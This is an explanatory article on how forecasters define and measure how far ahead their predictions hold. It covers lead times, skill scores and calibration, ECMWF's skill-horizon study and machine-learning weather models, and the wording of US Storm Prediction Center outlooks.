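# How Forecasters State the Period over Which Their Predictions Hold

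## The terms used to state how long a forecast holds

A forecast is a statement about something that has not yet happened or that nobody has yet observed. Most forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A weather model can predict a storm's location fairly well for tomorrow but hardly at all for three weeks ahead. Forecasts of populations, economies, epidemics and technology also lose accuracy, at very different speeds. Anyone who relies on a forecast therefore needs to know how far ahead to trust it. Some forecasters publish a tested limit, give wider ranges for more distant dates, or name a date on which the forecast lapses, but many give no indication.

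Neighbouring fields use the same words for different things, which causes confusion. "Horizon" can mean how far ahead a forecast goes or how far ahead it is useful, and "reliable" has a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one.

### Dates, lead times and lengths

Seasonal outlooks from the Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, illustrate the basic terms. On 20 August 2026, the *issue date*, the center released temperature and precipitation outlooks for thirteen overlapping three-month seasons, using no information from after that date. The forecaster, Scott Handel, explained the reasoning in the center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026). The *valid period* is the time a forecast describes, which is September to November 2026 for the first outlook and September to November 2027 for the last. The *lead time* is the gap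 between the issue date and the start of the valid period, which the center gives as half a month for the first outlook and 12.5 months for the last. The *forecast length* is how far ahead the whole set extends, here a little over fifteen months, to the end of November 2027.

Mason and Thomson, in *Weather forecasts*, a chapter written for health workers, define lead time in the same way. They call the valid period the "target period", and the lead time and target period together the "range".

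One valid period usually receives several forecasts. The August set included the winter of December 2026 to February 2027 at a lead of 3.5 months, and the Climate Prediction Center's *Long-Lead Forecast Release Schedule for 2026* put another outlook for the same winter on 19 November, at a lead of half a month. "The winter outlook" is thus an incomplete description without an issue date. The center replaces the full set every month and scheduled the replacement of the August one for 17 September, so the August outlook for winter went out of date well before winter began. (In regulation, "valid period" often means the time for which a document is officially in force. For the August set that would be four weeks.)

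The length of a forecast does not indicate how reliable it is. The center sets the length by the calendar, so every issue in the 2026 schedule covers thirteen seasons, whatever the state of the atmosphere. In August, Handel used dynamical models, which simulate the atmosphere and ocean physically, for only the first six lead times, and relied increasingly on trends of recent decades for the later ones. Handel also judged autumn to be less predictable than winter, even though autumn was nearer. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather across the Americas, was under way, and its effect on US temperatures is weak in autumn and greatest in winter.

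### Baseline and skill

An error figure alone does not show whether a forecast is good. Mason and Thomson give the example of a desert, where a forecaster who always predicts a dry day is nearly always right but useless. For the same reason, comparing the accuracy of rainfall forecasts for Arica, Chile, which is very dry, and Buenaventura, Colombia, which is very wet, mostly measures the difference between their climates.

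The remedy is a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast against which to judge the real one. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, names the usual candidates: random chance, persistence (conditions stay as they are now) and climatology (the long-run record for that place and time of year). *Skill* is the improvement over the baseline:

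skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

If the forecast is wrong by 2 degrees on average and the baseline by 4, skill is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so the forecast has removed half of the baseline's error. If both are wrong by 4 degrees, skill is 1 − 4/4 = 0. If the forecast is wrong by 6 degrees and the baseline by 4, skill is −0.5, and a user would do better with the baseline. The score has a maximum of 1, for a forecast without error, and no lower bound. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for meteorologists, includes an exercise on a common mistake. If the baseline is off by 2 degrees, a skill of 0.25 means that the forecast's error is a quarter smaller, or 1.5 degrees.

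For single-number forecasts, the error in the formula is often the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between forecast and outcome. Forecasts that give a distribution of possible outcomes need a different measure, commonly the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the value that occurred. A forecast scores well if it puts most of its probability close to the outcome. For a single-number forecast, the score reduces to the absolute error.

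A statement of a forecast's skill is incomplete without the baseline used for comparison. Mason and Thomson warn that a forecast may do better than one simple baseline and worse than another, and that a forecaster who picks a weak baseline can make almost any forecast look skilful.

### Absolute, relative and potential horizons

The *reliability horizon* of a forecast is the longest lead time at which forecasts of its kind still meet a stated standard, so different standards give different horizons. In *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) calculate the horizon from a score, a tolerance for error, and something to check the forecast against. The forecaster computes the score at each lead time, and the horizon is the lead time at which the score first falls outside the tolerance.

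A forecast has an *absolute horizon* when the tolerance is a figure fixed in advance, and a *relative horizon* when the tolerance is the baseline's error. The test for a relative horizon is whether skill has fallen to zero. The invented temperature errors below illustrate the difference.

| Lead time (days) | Forecast error (°C) | Baseline error (°C) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
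| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

For a user who can accept errors of up to 2 degrees, the absolute horizon is three days. The relative horizon is nine days, because that is when the forecast stops beating the baseline. Between day 3 and day 9, the forecast is better than the baseline but not accurate enough for this user. For a fruit grower who can accept errors of only 1 degree, the same forecasts would have an absolute horizon of one day and the same relative horizon of nine days.

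The order can also be reversed. *The ecological forecast horizon revisited* (2024), an earlier draft by the same team, tested forecasts of soil temperature at thirteen French measuring stations over two weeks in February 2022. The forecasts came from aiLand, a machine-learning imitation of the European weather centre's physical land model, ecLand. The absolute horizon used a tolerance of 1.5 degrees, and the relative horizon used ecLand as the baseline. At the soil surface the median absolute horizon was 6 hours and the median relative horizon 12 hours. At a depth of 5 to 20 centimetres the absolute horizon lasted the full two weeks, while the relative one was only 42 hours. Temperature changes slowly at that depth, so errors stayed within the tolerance throughout. But aiLand's advantage over ecLand came from starting with actual soil measurements, which ecLand did not have, and it disappeared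 within two days. The 42-hour limit therefore matters to someone deciding whether to feed in the measurements, but not to someone who only needs to be right within 1.5 degrees.

The revised paper used each station's own climatology as the baseline. Repeated forecasts at one station had an average relative horizon of 6 hours at the surface and about 11 days in the deepest layer. In the middle layer, the forecasts never reached their limit during the test. The revised paper also changed the score and the choice of starting dates, so the change in baseline does not explain the whole shift. Still, aiLand clearly has no single relative horizon.

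Absolute horizons depend just as heavily on the tolerance. Wesselkamp and colleagues ran a forest model, iLand, for 269 sites in the city forest of Freiburg, simulating trees from age 45 to age 110. They counted a forecast of tree height as failed once its error exceeded the distance to the neighbouring yield class, a forestry grade for how productive a stand is. By that standard, the average forecast for Douglas fir failed at a lead time of zero. When they allowed an error of two classes, the horizon for three of the five species was the full 65 years. Each stand had only three real measurements, so they checked the forecasts against heights reconstructed from forestry tables. For that reason, they present the exercise as a demonstration of the method and do not judge iLand by it.

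The third kind, the *potential horizon*, requires no observations. The forecaster treats one simulated run of the model as if it were reality and asks how long the model can predict it. The spread of the forecasts widens with lead time until it matches the long-run spread of the simulated system. At that point, the forecast is no more informative than the long-run average. Wesselkamp and colleagues did this with the Ricker equation, a textbook model of population growth, using 1,000 simulated runs. The limit was 9 generations from one starting point. Over many starting points, the mean of the individual limits was about 16 generations, with a standard deviation of 12, but averaging the skill scores first and then finding the limit gave 22 generations, more than a third higher.

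A potential horizon is an upper estimate, because it assumes the model is a perfect copy of the system. Pennekamp (2019) distinguishes the predictability a given model achieves from the highest that any model could achieve, and notes that a poor result alone does not show whether the model is bad or the system is random. All three horizons depend on the model used, and a better model may lengthen them.

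In systems driven by outside forces, such as soil under changing weather, a forecast can lose skill during a turbulent part of the year and regain it at longer lead times. A single number also leaves out this recovery. Wesselkamp and colleagues record when a forecast first fails, which is a cautious choice for such systems.

They also write that ecologists rarely report any such limit, so users do not know how far ahead to trust a forecast. This is their judgment rather than a count of papers, though the confusion over terms supports it. In their first draft, they used "forecast horizon" for the point at which a forecast fails. In the revision, they use it for the forecast's length, call the point of failure the "forecast limit", and use "lead time" to refer to the target date instead of a gap. Wesselkamp (2025), in *Predictability or pondering prediction*, argues for publishing the limit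 with the forecast so that users can see where and when a model is "good enough". Users still have to decide what a forecast is good enough for, since these limits measure its quality and not its value in a decision.

### Calibration, which specialists call reliability

Specialists in forecast verification use "reliability" in a narrow sense. A set of probability forecasts is reliable if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, for example if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. *Calibration* is a less ambiguous word for this property. The same test applies to a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. As Mason and Thomson put it, 70% intervals should contain the outcome 70% of the time. If they contain it less often, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident; if more often, they are too wide. Nobody can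 check calibration on a single forecast, because one outcome either falls inside the interval or does not.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being skillful. Bozzuto and Ives (2024) note that equal odds for heads and tails is an excellent statistical model of a coin toss but hardly helps anyone predict the next one. A weather forecast can likewise stay calibrated but lose skill as its lead time grows. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster might give the next day an 80% chance of rain on a third of days and 5% on the rest, with rain following at exactly those rates. If the error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, the forecaster's average error is 0.085. Always forecasting 30% gives an average error of 0.21, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.085/0.21, or about 0.6.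 For a day three weeks away, the same forecaster has no information beyond the town's usual rate of rain and says 30% every time. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they have zero skill because they are identical to the baseline.

A forecaster can therefore be calibrated at every lead time and still be of no use at the long ones. Good calibration supports trust in the stated probabilities, but it does not establish a reliability horizon, a term that uses "reliability" in its everyday sense. Forecasts can also beat the baseline while their intervals are far too narrow, in which case outcomes will fall outside the intervals more often than a user who takes them literally would expect.

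### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A plain forecast is a claim about what will happen. A *conditional forecast* is a claim about what will happen if stated assumptions hold, for example that these trees will reach 30 metres by 2060 if rainfall is normal. A *scenario* is a description of possible future conditions, such as a drier climate with more storms, and need not have a probability attached. A *projection* works out what would follow from a scenario. People use these terms loosely, and a projection closely resembles a conditional forecast, but the projection's author need not expect the scenario to come true. In their draft, Wesselkamp and colleagues distinguished forecasts from projections by whether the model uses verified forecasts of the surrounding conditions or scenarios.

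A projection may miss because its scenario never occurred, even if the model was sound, so a count of misses doesn't measure the quality of the model alone. Researchers can test the model separately by supplying the conditions that did occur. The soil tests came close to this by running aiLand on reconstructed past weather, which no forecaster has in advance. The resulting horizons are therefore for a conditional forecast of soil temperature given the weather, and the researchers expect that errors in the weather input would shorten them. River forecasts, which must use weather forecasts, have an estimated limit of ten to fourteen days.

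### The assumption that the system stays the same

Every horizon based on observations is calculated from past data. The forecaster collects old forecasts, or reruns a model on old data, then averages the errors at each lead time and finds where the average no longer meets the standard. Applying that result to a new forecast assumes that errors will grow as they did before. In their draft, Wesselkamp and colleagues call this condition "permanence of the system" and add that a meteorite strike would make all forecasting obsolete.

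Less dramatic changes also cause problems, which can first appear in the baseline. The Climate Prediction Center defines "normal" using the years 1991 to 2020. Handel compared the most recent fifteen years with that period and found that the warming in autumn was among the strongest of any season. When the baseline is out of date in this way, a forecaster can show skill by favoring warmer-than-normal forecasts, without any insight into the particular season ahead.

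A *structural break*, a lasting change in how the system behaves, is a more serious problem because it makes past forecast errors a poor guide to future ones at every lead time. Forecasts issued before the break may begin to fail soon after it, which gives a warning. But only forecasts issued after the break can show how far ahead it is possible to predict under the new conditions, and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check.

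## How the European weather centre measures the limit of useful skill

Weather forecasters can measure a reliability horizon more thoroughly than most, because they issue forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within weeks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global weather models. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, its researchers Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured the lead time at which the centre's forecasts stop being better than the historical record. For conditions at a particular place and moment, this was mostly between 16 and 23 days. An older, stricter rule puts the limit at about ten days.

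### Why errors in the starting state set a limit

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates, in short steps, how it will change. The estimate is always slightly wrong because instruments are imperfect and do not measure everywhere. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states grow more different over time, and the error grows until the forecast resembles the real weather no more closely than a random past day from the same season would.

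Suppose that the starting error is 0.25 degrees, that errors double every two days, and that two random days differ by 8 degrees on average. The error reaches 8 degrees after five doublings, or ten days. If better instruments halve the starting error to 0.125 degrees, the forecast gains one doubling and lasts twelve days. In general:

limit = doubling time × log₂(random-day error ÷ starting error)

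Extending the limit from ten days to twenty would require a starting error 32 times smaller. This example is simplified because real errors grow more slowly as they approach their maximum.

Estimates of the doubling time of forecast errors have fallen. Buizza and Leutbecher list five days in 1966, three in 1969, about two in 1982 and as little as one and a half in 2002. Yet the 2002 study found some skill up to about three weeks ahead once the model's systematic errors were corrected. A shorter doubling time does not necessarily mean a shorter limit, because the size of the starting error and the model's faults also affect the limit.

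The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasters may be unable to push the limit back forever by reducing the error. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and spread to the larger scales. Better observations leave errors only in ever smaller features, so each improvement extends the limit by less than the last. If the doubling time were fixed, each halving of the error would extend the limit by the same amount.

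Whether these gains add up to a finite total depends on how the wind's energy is distributed across scales. At scales of up to a few hundred kilometres, kinetic energy falls with wavenumber K (the number of waves that fit around the globe) roughly as K^(−5/3). The time an error needs to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is then proportional to size^(2/3), so each halving of the size multiplies the time by about 0.63. If the last step takes one day, all the steps together take 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … days, which never exceeds about 2.7 days however small the original error. If energy fell as K^(−3), as it nearly does at the largest scales of the atmosphere, every step would take equally long and the total would have no limit.

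For one version of his simplified atmosphere, Lorenz calculated a predictability limit of 16.8 days. He wrote of a sea gull's wings changing the weather, an idea later called the butterfly effect. Buizza and Leutbecher accept that such small disturbances can change the weather, but cite later work showing that they do not matter in practice for present-day forecasts, which start with much larger errors.

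### Ensembles and the score used to judge them

Once a single forecast's error has stopped growing, its mean squared error is twice the natural variance of the weather. Always forecasting the long-run average gives a mean squared error equal to that variance. Near the limit, a single forecast is therefore less accurate than the long-run average, even though it still contains some information.

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same period from slightly different starting states. In the period that Buizza and Leutbecher studied, ECMWF ran its model 51 times, once from the best estimate of the starting state and 50 times with small changes to that estimate. It also randomly varied how the model represented physical processes, to account for uncertainty in the model itself. If 40 of the 51 members have rain, the raw probability of rain is 40/51, or 78%. The members spread apart as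 lead time increases, and in a good ensemble they eventually cover the same range as the historical record.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a forecast distribution with the outcome, has the formula:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − x_obs)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or lower, and H is the step from 0 to 1 at the observed value x_obs. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the score has the same unit as the variable.

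Suppose four ensemble members predict 10, 12, 14 and 16 degrees, and the actual temperature is 13. F is 0.25 and the step is 0 between 10 and 12 degrees, so this stretch contributes 0.25² × 2 = 0.125. The stretches from 12 to 13 and from 13 to 14 contribute 0.25 each, and the stretch from 14 to 16 contributes 0.125, for a total of 0.75 degrees. If the temperatures on this date in four past years were 4, 10, 16 and 22 degrees, a forecast made from those years would score 2.25 degrees. The ensemble's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.75/2.25, or about 0.67.

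### How Buizza and Leutbecher found the horizon

The centre used 107 ensemble forecasts, each 32 days long, issued on Mondays and Thursdays between July 2012 and July 2013. It first removed the model's systematic errors. For each forecast, it gathered 500 reruns of the model from the same time of year in the previous 20 years, calculated the average error at each location and lead time, and subtracted that error from the forecast.

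They built the baseline, a climatological ensemble, from 100 stretches of past weather, again from the same time of year over 20 years. They scored both ensembles with the CRPS and averaged the scores over each region and all the issue dates. The horizon is a relative one, defined as the lead time at which the forecast's advantage over the baseline is no longer statistically significant at the 99% level.

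The table gives the results for temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 kilometres up. The upper rows show results with details down to about 170 kilometres included, and the lower rows show results for only features of about 3,000 kilometres or more. A "more than" sign means that the forecasts still had an advantage when they ended.

| Smallest detail kept | Region | Single moment (days) | 2-day average (days) | 8-day average (days) |
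|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 km | Northern hemisphere | 23 | 25 | >28 |
| 170 km | Southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| 170 km | Tropics | 22 | 26 | >28 |
| 3,000 km | Northern hemisphere | >32 | >31 | >28 |
| 3,000 km | Southern hemisphere | 23 | 23.5 | >28 |
| 3,000 km | Tropics | 26.5 | 28 | >28 |

The limit differed for other variables. For the west–east wind at the same level, the horizon for forecasts of a single moment was 17 days in the northern hemisphere and 15.5 in the southern. For temperature much higher up, at 200 hPa, it was 28 days in the northern hemisphere.

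Averaging helps because it removes the details that become unpredictable first. If a storm arrives on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, both daily forecasts are wrong, but the weekly average hardly changes. The average depends more on slow influences such as sea temperature, soil moisture and the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical cloud and rain that travels eastwards over several weeks. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, point out that averaging also makes the baseline more accurate and so harder to beat. But it slows the growth of forecast errors too, and the net effect was that each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon.

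Part of this gain comes from how Buizza and Leutbecher count lead time. They measure it to the middle of the averaging period, so an eight-day average with a lead of 25 days begins on day 21 and includes earlier days, which are easier to forecast. To test whether this explained the whole gain, they compared the skill of the averaged forecasts with the average skill of the unaveraged ones. The averaged forecasts still did significantly better, so averaging itself accounts for some of the gain. For tropical temperature at 200 hPa, however, eight-day averaging lengthened the horizon by only a day, from 19.5 days to 20.5.

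The horizon also applies to the corrected forecasts, not the raw model output. Without the correction, the horizon for eight-day average temperature at 850 hPa in the tropics fell from more than 28 days to 6.5.

The measured horizon also depends on the number of forecasts, because a larger sample can detect a smaller advantage over the baseline. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface in the northern hemisphere, a standard measure of large-scale flow, the horizon was 21 to 22 days with all 107 forecasts, but 18.5 days with only 28 forecasts spread over the year. A warming climate could also lengthen the horizon artificially by making the baseline outdated.

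Buizza and colleagues warn that skill near the horizon is very small and that few users may be able to use it. They advise forecasters to look three to four weeks ahead only for broad features, such as whether a week will be warmer or colder than usual, and to wait until a few days ahead to predict the temperature on a given day in a given town. ECMWF now runs forecasts to 46 days, well beyond the horizon for daily detail. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, their annual review of the centre's performance, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) assess these longer forecasts largely through weekly averages.

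### The older rule of 0.6

Forecasters have long used a different standard, the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC). An anomaly is the difference between a value and the normal for that place and time of year. The ACC is the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies across a map. It is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

By convention, a forecast is useful while its ACC is at least 0.6. The figure comes from experience and not from theory: ECMWF (2015), in an older edition of its user guide, describes it as an empirical limit for skill in the largest weather patterns. A little algebra shows how demanding it is. If the forecast anomalies vary as much as the observed ones and neither has an overall bias, then:

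mean squared error ÷ natural variance = 2 × (1 − ACC)

At an ACC of 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the forecast is no better than the long-run average. At 0.6 the ratio is 0.8, so the forecast's squared error is a fifth lower than that of the long-run average. The rule therefore requires a modest margin over the long-run average, while Buizza and Leutbecher count any advantage they can detect.

This explains much of the gap between the two limits. According to ECMWF's user guide, the ACC typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9 for the unperturbed forecast and around day 10 for the ensemble average. *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?* (Mass, 2026) gives similar figures for the northern hemisphere: 8 days for the main American model, 10 for the American ensemble and 11 for the European forecasts. ECMWF's ensemble therefore has a horizon of about ten days by the ACC standard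 and about three weeks by the other. The centre tracks its progress by an even stricter standard, the lead time at which the ACC drops to 0.8.

### Machine-learning models in daily use

A machine-learning weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, without solving the equations of physics. Developers train it on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a longer forecast.

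ECMWF put its own machine-learning model, AIFS, into full operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July 2025. Haiden and colleagues found that the leading machine-learning models were as accurate at a given lead time as the centre's physics-based model was at a lead time about eight hours shorter. Mass puts the gain at about a day. On the ACC, the single machine-learning forecasts scored between the single physics-based forecast and the average of the physics-based ensemble. The new AIFS ensemble compared more favourably, with improvements of up to 25%, though ECMWF's newsletter also reports worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere.

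These gains have lengthened the useful range by only hours, or perhaps a day. Haiden and colleagues also observed that the lead of machine-learning models tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data.

Running the models for longer exposes other problems. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns of physically impossible features beyond ten days, particularly beneath high ground. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and classified the failures as numerical instability, drift away from a realistic climate, or loss of the seasonal cycle.

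Two recent models avoid forecasting every detail step by step. The model in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) makes a long-range forecast in a single step, after training on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another machine-learning model. Its forecasts several weeks ahead were about as skilful as those of ECMWF's system. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather, which gives up detail to forecast further ahead, as Buizza and Leutbecher's averages do. It matched the ECMWF ensemble overall and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

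### How far ahead forecasting might be possible

Researchers have also estimated how long forecasts could remain skilful if the starting state were known much more accurately. They usually have a model forecast a slightly altered copy of its own simulation, which gives a potential horizon. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews such estimates. In detailed physics-based models, errors levelled off at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Another study concluded that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days, roughly five days more than now. An error-doubling time of a day and a half would imply about the same gain.

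Vonich and Hakim then searched for starting states that would have led to good forecasts of the real weather. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could work backwards from the forecast error to find which small changes in the starting state would reduce it. They made those changes, reran the forecast and repeated the process, first for two-day forecasts and then for longer and longer ones.

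For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the squared error at day 10 by 86% on average. In a subset of 61 cases optimised over 32 days, the error at day 15 was about as large as the ordinary forecast's error at day 5. The ACC stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at day 33.

No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the method uses the following month's weather to find the starting state. The 27.5 days therefore fall entirely within the period it had already fitted. Forecasts optimised over only 14 days give a fairer test, and they remained more accurate than ordinary ones until near day 30, but Vonich and Hakim have no way of finding those starting states in real time either.

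It is also doubtful whether the new starting states were closer to the truth, since they might have offset GraphCast's own faults instead. When Vonich and Hakim fed them into another machine-learning model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, the error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather cannot use all of the optimised information.

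Vonich and Hakim tested this further in a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). They left the starting state alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%, but with a greater risk of fitting the model only to one particular ten-day stretch of weather. The size of the improvement therefore does not show how much of the original error came from the starting state. They write that these results make their earlier reading, that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days, less certain.

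Another difficulty is that models of this kind do not reproduce the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four recent machine-learning ensembles, starting from one date in June 2021. Errors spread from smaller to larger scales, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of very small errors. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that this might not be a fault, because if forecasts without that growth can follow the real weather for a month, small errors may affect the large scales only weakly.

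Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing growth to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. The networks learn how those processes affect larger weather patterns on average, but not the errors the processes would introduce. To test this, the researchers ran four published versions of Pangu-Weather, trained to step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version kept its ACC above 0.6 for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in physics-based models, but its ACC stayed above 0.6 for only 2.0 days.

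The 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own accumulated errors may explain part of that drop. But the researchers found the same pattern in a simple mathematical system where they controlled exactly what was in the training data. Networks trained on every scale reproduced the rapid error growth but forecast the large scales about seven times worse. If this explanation is right, a machine-learning model can forecast next week's weather very well and still be a poor guide to how far ahead weather can be forecast at all.

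## How United States weather services word forecasts at different ranges

Government forecasters in the United States handle the limits of prediction mainly by changing the form of the forecast as the range increases. For tomorrow they give times and places, for next week broad areas, and for next season only the odds that it will be warmer or wetter than usual. In some products they leave a day blank and label it with the reason.

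### The official ranges

The names of the ranges come from the World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (2023), part of the technical regulations for national weather services. The organization last amended this edition in June 2024.

| Range | How far ahead | What the forecast describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcasting | 0 to 2 hours | Current and expected weather |
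| Very short range | Up to 12 hours | Weather |
| Short range | 12 to 72 hours | Weather |
| Medium range | 72 to 240 hours | Weather |
| Extended range | 10 to 30 days | Usually averages, as departures from the climate normal |
| Long range | 30 days to 2 years | Averages for a month, three months or a season, as departures from normal |
| Climate forecasting | Beyond 2 years | Expected climate, including natural and human influences |

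The main change in wording comes at day ten. Forecasters might predict 18 degrees and light rain in Boston on a Thursday afternoon within that range, but beyond it they usually predict averages, for example that the second half of the month will be a degree warmer than normal. This fits evidence from the European weather centre that averages stay predictable for longer than daily detail.

The definitions of these ranges set no standard of accuracy, so they do not show how far ahead a forecast is reliable. Forecasts of a thunderstorm and a heatwave six days away are both medium-range, although the heatwave is much easier to predict. The boundaries also vary between organizations. The American Meteorological Society, the professional body for US meteorologists, begins the medium range at two days, not three, in its 2021 statement *Weather Analysis and Forecasting*.

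The World Meteorological Organization requires the major forecasting centres to check their accuracy by standard procedures and to publish guidance on the strengths and limitations of their products. They must update that guidance after every significant change to their forecasting system, because an old record of errors may not describe a new model.

### Severe storms from day 1 to day 8

Severe thunderstorms are small and short-lived, so their details become unpredictable within days. The Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the National Weather Service in Oklahoma, sets out the rules for forecasting them in its guide *SPC Convective Outlooks*, updated on 3 March 2026. Day 1 is the day of issue, and each later day runs from 12:00 Universal Time (UTC) to 12:00 the next day. Every probability is the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a given point, an area about the size of a large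 city. "Severe" means a tornado, hail at least an inch across, or thunderstorm gusts of at least 50 knots (58 mph).

| Day | Hazards | Lowest probability on the map | Highest probability on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Tornadoes, wind and hail separately | 2% for tornadoes, 5% for wind and hail | 60% for tornadoes and hail, 90% for wind |
| 3 | All three combined | 5% | 60% |
| 4 to 8 | All three combined | 15% | 30% |

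As lead time increases, forecasters first stop distinguishing between hazards and then stop showing small probabilities. In *SPC Convective Outlooks*, the 2020 version of the guide, Grams and Bunting say the day 3 outlook combines the hazards into one figure because the type of severe weather is less certain at that range. The center also updates outlooks for nearer days more often, issuing the day 1 outlook five times a day, the day 2 and day 3 outlooks twice, and the day 4 to 8 outlook once.

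A probability of 15% is high for a rare event. Grams and Bunting give the example of a place where the normal chance of a tornado within 25 miles on a certain date is 1%, so a forecast of 15% means fifteen times the usual risk. On days 4 to 8, when the figure covers all three hazards, a 15% area corresponds to "slight", the second level on the center's five-step risk scale (marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate and high).

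Because the lowest probability shown rises from 5% on day 3 to 15% on day 4, a risk area can appear on the map even when the forecasters' estimate has not changed. If they put the chance of severe weather at 8% in both outlooks, the place is blank on the day 4 map but falls inside the 5% area the next morning, when the same date has become day 3. The maps followed this pattern in April 2026. Severe Weather Outlook's *Outlook for Sunday, April 12* (2026), a page on a private website that republishes the center's forecasts, shows no risk area for Wednesday 8 April in the outlook issued on 5 April. The next day's outlook, as Severe Weather Outlook (2026) reproduced it, had a 5% area for that Wednesday. The forecasters may have become more worried overnight, but an unchanged estimate could also have produced both maps.

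### "Potential too low" and "predictability too low"

When Storm Prediction Center forecasters draw no risk area for one of days 4 to 8, they must choose between two labels. The center currently uses "potential too low" to mean that a probability of severe storms of 15% or more appears highly unlikely that day. "Predictability too low" means that severe storms may be possible, but the forecast scenarios differ too much for forecasters to say where, or whether, they will occur.

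The Storm Prediction Center's *Day 4-8 Severe Weather Outlook* (2025), an archived forecast from 8 April of that year, came with a longer definition of "predictability too low" that listed three possible causes: large differences between individual model runs, a large spread within ensembles, and little continuity from one run of a model to the next. The 2026 guide lists only a large spread in the scenarios. Neither version sets a threshold for disagreement, so the forecaster on duty decides how much is too much.

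Severe Weather Outlook's *Outlook for Saturday, April 25* (2026) preserves the outlook of 18 April 2026, which uses both labels. The forecaster, Bentley, issued it at 2:40 a.m. Central time for the five days beginning Tuesday 21 April.

| Day | Date | Entry on the map | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tuesday 21 April | Potential too low | The air would be too dry |
| 5 | Wednesday 22 April | Predictability too low | Moisture would be returning, but more than an isolated threat looked unlikely |
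| 6 | Thursday 23 April | 15% area in Oklahoma and Kansas | Severe storms looked likely there however the upper-air pattern developed |
| 7 | Friday 24 April | Predictability too low | Severe storms looked likely, but their location was unclear |
| 8 | Saturday 25 April | Predictability too low | Severe storms looked likely to continue, with the same uncertainty |

Bentley gave a probability for day 6 but none for day 5. The limit depended on the weather pattern, not on a fixed number of days. The different model solutions all led to storms in roughly the same place on Thursday but not on Friday.

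Friday's map was blank, yet Bentley wrote that severe weather was likely, because the map shows the chance near each point, while the text was about the chance of severe weather somewhere in the region. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure that severe storms will hit one of three equally likely areas on Friday, and the storms would come within 25 miles of 40% of the points in the area they hit. The chance at any one point is then 0.90 × 1/3 × 0.40, or 12%, which is too low to appear on the map. If the models later agree on one of the areas, the chance at each point there rises to 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%, and the point falls inside a 30% area. The forecasters are now more confident about where the storms will occur, but they are still 90% sure that storms will occur at all.

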